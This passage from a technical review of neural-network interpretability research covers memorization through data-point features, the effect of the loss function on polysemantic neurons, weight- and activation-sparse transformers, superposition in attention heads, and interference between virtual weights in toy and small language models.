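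The correction's implications for double descent are less clear, because the note discusses training loss but not test loss. The original bump lies in the range where optimization failed, so failed runs may account for part of it. If training always found the best solution, test loss might not fall until about 500,000 examples. However, the bump also appeared with four hidden dimensions, where training is more reliable, and it grew with longer training. If unfinished training were the only cause, the bump should have shrunk instead. These are inferences, and measuring the test loss of the better-optimized networks would settle the question.

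### Do larger networks store data points this way?

In larger networks the true features are unknown, but the training examples are not, so researchers can look for data-point features directly. Olah, in a comment on the 2023 paper, tried this on a network with 512 hidden neurons trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Since an example in a real network probably activates some ordinary features too, Olah looked for the direction v in which it stands out most:

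Dᵢ* = maxᵥ (v·hᵢ)² / Σⱼ(v·hⱼ)²

Most images scored about the same, but a few scored almost 100 times higher, and these tended to be odd-looking digits. Hobbhahn replicated the result and warned that the measure can be tricky to compute. Olah called the evidence far from conclusive. A high score means that an image produces unusual activations, which an odd digit might do even in a network that wasn't trained on it. Scoring images from outside the training set would be a useful control.

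The closest theoretical result is in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which studies a small ReLU network that removes noise from its input, the basic task of image generators such as Stable Diffusion. If the network has at least as many hidden neurons as training examples, and the examples point sufficiently away from one another, it has a local minimum in which each example is stored directly in one neuron's weights. With plentiful data, there is a minimum in which the weights capture the data's statistics instead. If some examples are duplicates, there is a minimum in which the network memorizes those and generalizes on the rest, much as with Jermyn's repeated examples.

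The researchers trained such networks on face photographs and found both patterns. The weights contained copies of the photographs after training on five images, and general statistics after training on 10,000. In Stable Diffusion and two other image generators, memorized images also produced spiky activations, concentrated on a few neurons. This is good evidence that networks can store individual examples, but it does not test storage in superposition, because each example has its own neuron in the memorizing case.

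Other studies find that memorization and general rules can share the same neurons. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, with up to 80 percent of the training answers wrong. The networks fitted the wrong answers and did poorly on new problems. But when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, test accuracy became nearly perfect. The remaining frequencies held most of the memorized errors. Separating memorization from the general rule by sorting whole neurons worked less well.

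*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) also uses modular arithmetic and estimates how many features a network represents. The estimate dropped sharply just as the network began to generalize. This is consistent with the network switching from many data-point features to a few general ones, but a count of features cannot show what each one represented.

The evidence from language models is less direct. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) split the weights of OLMo-2 7B into components and ranked them by how strongly changing each one affects the loss averaged over many texts. Components with little average effect mattered more for memorized passages, and removing them suppressed recitation. This would be expected if each passage used its own narrow set of directions, but the researchers did not isolate a direction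 for any single passage. They think memorization is probably spread widely across the weights.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorization in bits, by how much a trained model helps compress its training data. They first used random sequences, which offer nothing to generalize from. Small GPT-style models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter before leveling off. On real text, test loss worsened as the dataset approached the model's capacity and improved quickly once the dataset exceeded it.

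Events happened in the same order in the toy model. But Morris and colleagues did not examine internal directions, so their result agrees with the data-point account without testing it. They also suggest a different cause, which is that a model that has run out of capacity has to share information between examples. Jermyn's weight-decay test counted against this kind of explanation in the toy network, although weight decay is only one way to limit capacity.

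Image generators go through a similar sequence. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, trained them on increasingly large datasets. The generators copied training images when the dataset was small and produced new ones when it was large. In between, some outputs were "spurious", meaning that a model repeatedly generated nearly the same image, which was not in the training set. These images loosely resemble the toy model's clusters, since both appear when a network can no longer store every example separately. Larger generators needed larger datasets to make the transition, which fits the capacity explanation. Pham's classification relies on the images themselves and does not show how the networks store information about them.

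In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) worked out mathematically when a model can learn a rule and also memorize exceptions with random labels. Spare capacity makes both possible, and regularization affects how the model divides its capacity between the two. Their exact results cover models whose internal features are fixed in advance, so these results cannot show whether training would create a feature for each example.

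A network can also memorize without such features. *Computation in Superposition* describes a six-neuron network trained to recognize the names of eight famous athletes. Some of its neurons each responded to several athletes, and the network combined their outputs, as expected under superposition. Other neurons worked in pairs, with weights for an athlete's first and last names that cancel, so a correct name activates neither neuron and a mismatched name activates one. Two such neurons can memorize any number of names, as long as no first or last name occurs twice. They map every memorized name to the same point, so a search for one direction per example would find nothing.

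## How to check whether the toy results hold in language models

Most of the toy networks described so far minimize squared error, and none has attention heads, whereas language models minimize a different loss and rely on attention. Language models also pass information through successive layers, so understanding their computations requires understanding the connections between features as well as the features themselves. Anthropic and other groups have examined each of these points, first in further toy models and then in small language models.

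### The loss function

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. Bricken and colleagues built a small example in which this loss favors a polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

The example has one neuron that either fires or doesn't, and four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one feature is present at a time, and each determines a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly when A is present but otherwise has to guess among three tokens. If the neuron fires on A and B, the model always has to guess, but only between two tokens.

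| The neuron fires on | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A only | ¾ · ln 3 ≈ 0.82 | ¾ · ⅔ = 0.5 |
| A and B | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.5 |

The squared-error column is an addition to the published example. It compares the predicted probabilities with a target of 1 for the right token and 0 for the others, so an even guess among k tokens has a squared error of 1 − 1/k. The tie in squared error is consistent with the toy decoders, where the negative-bias recipe only had to steer training toward one of several equally good solutions. Under cross-entropy, a similar recipe might have to steer training toward a solution with a higher loss.

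In this example, the cross-entropy loss equals ln 4 minus the information the neuron carries. An on-off neuron carries the most information when it fires half the time, and A and B together occur half the time. This is true whether or not A and B have anything in common. But the argument depends on a shortage of neurons, because with three neurons, one each for A, B and C, the model would make no errors.

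Bricken and colleagues had hoped to prevent superposition by training language models in which few neurons are active at once. They even trained models in which only one neuron in the layer fires at a time, which rules out superposition within the layer. Individual neurons still responded to unrelated things, as one would expect from the example.

Brian Chen and Chris Olah described two stranger cases in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), both from one-layer language models trained to have sparse activations. In the first, a single neuron responded to "it's", to "and/" and to "many of" or "some of". No other neuron distinguished these cases, yet the model made sensible predictions for each. A transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, a running vector that also carries information about the current token, and this information resolved the neuron's ambiguity.

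To rule this out, Chen and Olah trained another model in which the neurons' output replaced the residual stream, though this change severely hurt performance. One neuron in this model fired weakly on personal pronouns and strongly on the "m" of "diplomacy". When the neuron fired weakly, the model predicted words such as "was" or "said", and when it fired strongly, the model predicted "acy".

An output layer can read such a code with simple arithmetic. Suppose a neuron's strength is x and the scores of three tokens are x, 3x − 3 and 5x − 8. At a strength of 1, the scores are 1, 0 and −3, so the first token scores highest. At 2, they are 2, 3 and 2, so the second does. At 3, they are 3, 6 and 7, so the third does. Someone who looks only at the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly would find "diplomacy" and miss the pronouns.

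Bricken and colleagues concluded that training for sparse activations cannot produce fully monosemantic language models. They instead used sparse autoencoders, which leave the language model unchanged. A sparse autoencoder is a second, usually wider network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a small number of active units. It minimizes squared error plus a sparsity penalty, so the cross-entropy argument doesn't apply to it. Bricken and colleagues mainly studied an autoencoder that split the activity of 512 neurons into 4,096 features, though their largest had 131,072.

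### Sparse training since 2023

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes an earlier design with sparse activations, the softmax linear unit, in which strongly active neurons suppress the rest. This made more neurons monosemantic, but the suppressed ones stayed polysemantic, and a later normalization step could amplify their weak signals.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the weights instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few input and output connections. The researchers also kept only a quarter of the activations. Making the activations much sparser worsened the trade-off between ability and interpretability.

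They then pruned the models to find the smallest circuit that could still perform each of 20 simple tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with similar loss. One circuit uses nine connections to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quote, and another distinguishes single from double quotes. An attention head then moves that information to the end of the string.

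These results don't contradict Anthropic's conclusion, which concerned sparse activations and *fully* monosemantic models. Gao and colleagues' models also minimize cross-entropy and are still partly polysemantic. Some components respond to one concept across all the training data, but other concepts are spread over several components that also have other functions. One component's activation strength represents how deeply a list is nested, though its different strengths all belong to one concept. The results do weaken the broader view that changing the architecture is futile. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

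The pruned circuits also need checking. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicated the smaller circuits on two of three language tasks, with a weaker result on the third. But pruning also found a circuit of about 30 components for the nonsense task of predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. In another test, many pruned circuits failed on prompts that the full model got right 81 percent of the time. Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. Part of the problem may be that Drori set removed components to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values.

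Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights instead of circuits. They removed one weight at a time, had a language model describe the passages where this changed the predictions, and tested the description on new text. They found reliable descriptions for 15 percent of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models and 9.6 percent in a sparse model of Drori's, compared with 1.5 percent in a dense model with the same architecture as Drori's. Such a description identifies when a weight matters but doesn't fully explain what it does.

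Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) challenge Anthropic's verdict more directly in *Sparse Transformer*, because they did make activations sparse. Their five-layer model, trained on simple children's stories, has 8,192 neurons per layer and allows only eight to fire at a time. To score a neuron, they had a language model describe the text that activated it most, then use the description to tell active examples from inactive ones. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The average was 0.866 for the sparse model, compared with 0.605 for a dense model with the same loss and 0.667 for a dense model of the same width.

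So sparse activations can make neurons much easier to interpret, at least in a small and very wide model. This is a weaker result than full monosemanticity. The test favored examples with strong activations, so it could miss a second meaning that appears at low strength, as with the pronouns. The simple stories may also contain so few features that a model with 8,192 neurons has little of the shortage of neurons that the one-neuron example depends on.

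Korznikov and colleagues also deliberately created a shortage of neurons by training a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers, which has eight times as many. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80 percent of each dense neuron's association with the sparse layer. One dense neuron responded to a mixture of body parts, time expressions and other unrelated patterns. This experiment is close to Anthropic's January 2024 suggestion to build a monosemantic model and then compress it.

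### Attention heads

An attention head determines which earlier tokens the model attends to, and the head's output weights, which Anthropic calls OV weights, determine what information it moves from those tokens to the current position. If a model has more attention patterns to learn than heads, it might store the patterns in superposition, as a layer of neurons does with features.

Anthropic first reported this in May 2023. The team trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens with extra copies of certain skip-trigrams, patterns in which an earlier token and the current token together predict the next one. For example, if 0 has appeared earlier, 4 follows 1 and 5 follows 2. One head can't learn both rules by looking back at 0, because the information it copies from there doesn't depend on the current token. When there were more such conflicting rules than heads, the models spread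 each rule across at least two heads.

Two months later, Anthropic worked out the algorithm in a model with two heads and became less sure that this was superposition. In the idealized version, the first head attends to the current token and always raises the score of that token's partner, so a 1 raises the score of 4. If there is a 0, the second head attends to it and adds nothing. Otherwise, the second head attends to the current token and cancels the first head's effect. Two heads can implement many of these rules without error. Trained models are messier, because each head takes the first role for some rules and the second role for others. A rule that involves several heads is therefore not enough to show superposition.

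The January 2024 update introduced a model much more like the one in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). The model has five attention features, each with its own attention pattern and output weights, and the network has to reproduce their combined effect with only two heads. It learns how much each feature contributes to each head, and applies the same mixture to the attention patterns and the output weights. A ReLU follows, and the loss is squared error. When the researchers plotted each feature's two contributions as a point, the arrangement strongly resembled the geometry in the 2022 paper.

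Multiplying out the two mixtures explains the resemblance. If mᵢ is the pair of numbers for feature i, the two heads apply feature j's output weights to feature i's attention pattern with strength mᵢ·mⱼ. These strengths are the same dot products as in WᵀW, and the ones between different features are again interference. Superposition tended to appear only when the output weights were sparse, which makes sense because two features then seldom write to the same places.

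This model takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't show that a transformer would learn such an arrangement. In *Progress on Attention* (April 2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for evidence in an 18-layer language model. They trained a 100,000-feature replacement for an attention layer, in which each feature could combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the replacement needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features became harder to interpret.

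The team also found signs of sharing across layers. A sparse autoencoder trained on two attention layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders to reach the same error. The team called the results significant evidence of attention superposition. However, the two-head algorithm from 2023 also spreads its rules over several heads, so it might do badly under a one-head restriction too. The comparison shows that single heads are poor units of analysis, but it doesn't establish how the heads divide the computation.

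The replacement layer also does not explain why a head attends to particular tokens, because it copies its attention patterns from the original model. The team called this the biggest remaining question. Its first attempts to rebuild the patterns from simple features did not match the originals well.

### Weights between features

Superposition also affects the connections between features. Suppose two neighboring layers each store 100 features in 20 dimensions. A complete table of connections between their features has 10,000 entries, called virtual weights, but the matrix that links the layers has only 400 numbers. The virtual weights can't all vary independently, so adding one useful connection also changes others, which Anthropic calls weight superposition.

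In the May 2023 notes, Olah calculated the interference between two connections as the dot product of their source features multiplied by the dot product of their target features. Suppose both layers arrange their features in a pentagon. Two connections from the same source to neighboring targets have an interference of 1 × 0.31, or 0.31. If the sources are neighbors too, the interference is only about 0.10. If the two sources are on far sides of the pentagon, and so are the two targets, it is (−0.81) × (−0.81), or about 0.65. Interference between connections sometimes seems to help, unlike interference between features.

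Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied the problem by reinterpreting the 2022 model as a circuit that copies each feature to itself. Ideally, the virtual weight from each feature to itself would be 1 and all other virtual weights would be 0. The actual weights are the entries of WᵀW. They give two main definitions of interference. The first is the difference between the actual and ideal weights. The second, also used in the later language-model experiment, counts a weight as interference if removing it does not raise the loss.

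One experiment compared two networks trained from different random seeds, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions and each feature active 2 percent of the time. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly and the interference weights became more structured but still didn't match. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they compared features from two language models.

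Real weights are easy to spot in this version because they are large. Olah and colleagues therefore built a harder version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a random circuit in place of copying. Real and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights no longer worked. The researchers had to search for settings that produced this overlap, and the overlap did not last when they trained the networks to convergence.

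In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) then tested the idea in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its 1,024 neurons with 4,096 more interpretable features and wrote out every connection among tokens, positions, features and outputs, which produced about 331 million virtual weights.

Each weight can be measured by its effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's predictions, and its helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises without it. The token "IN" in "ACETYLCHOLINE" shows why size alone is misleading. Its largest direct connection to an output favors "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. Sorting by effectiveness moves that connection far down the list and puts the correct continuation, "E", in second place. This is strong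 evidence that interference weights exist in language models, because the connection is between two known tokens and doesn't depend on a method for finding features.

The loss started at about 3.4 nats (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms). Removing the least effective 70 percent of the virtual weights raised it by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, but those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful.

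The remaining weights were still far from a readable program. In a random sample, 47.6 percent of the weights helped on average, suggesting about 158 million in the whole model. Many of these effects were tiny, but the 2.4 percent of weights that account for 90 percent of the total benefit number about 8 million, nearly three times the original parameter count. Performance suffered badly when the researchers kept only about as many virtual weights as the model has parameters.

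Turner and colleagues doubt that a better way of ranking weights would help much. They suspect that the features are the problem, since some are still polysemantic and a different set might need fewer connections. The toy models also assume that features are separate items, which may not always be true. In another May 2023 experiment, Olah and Batson arranged features continuously around a circle, like the possible angles of a curve, and found preliminary signs that a network divides the circle into discrete pieces.
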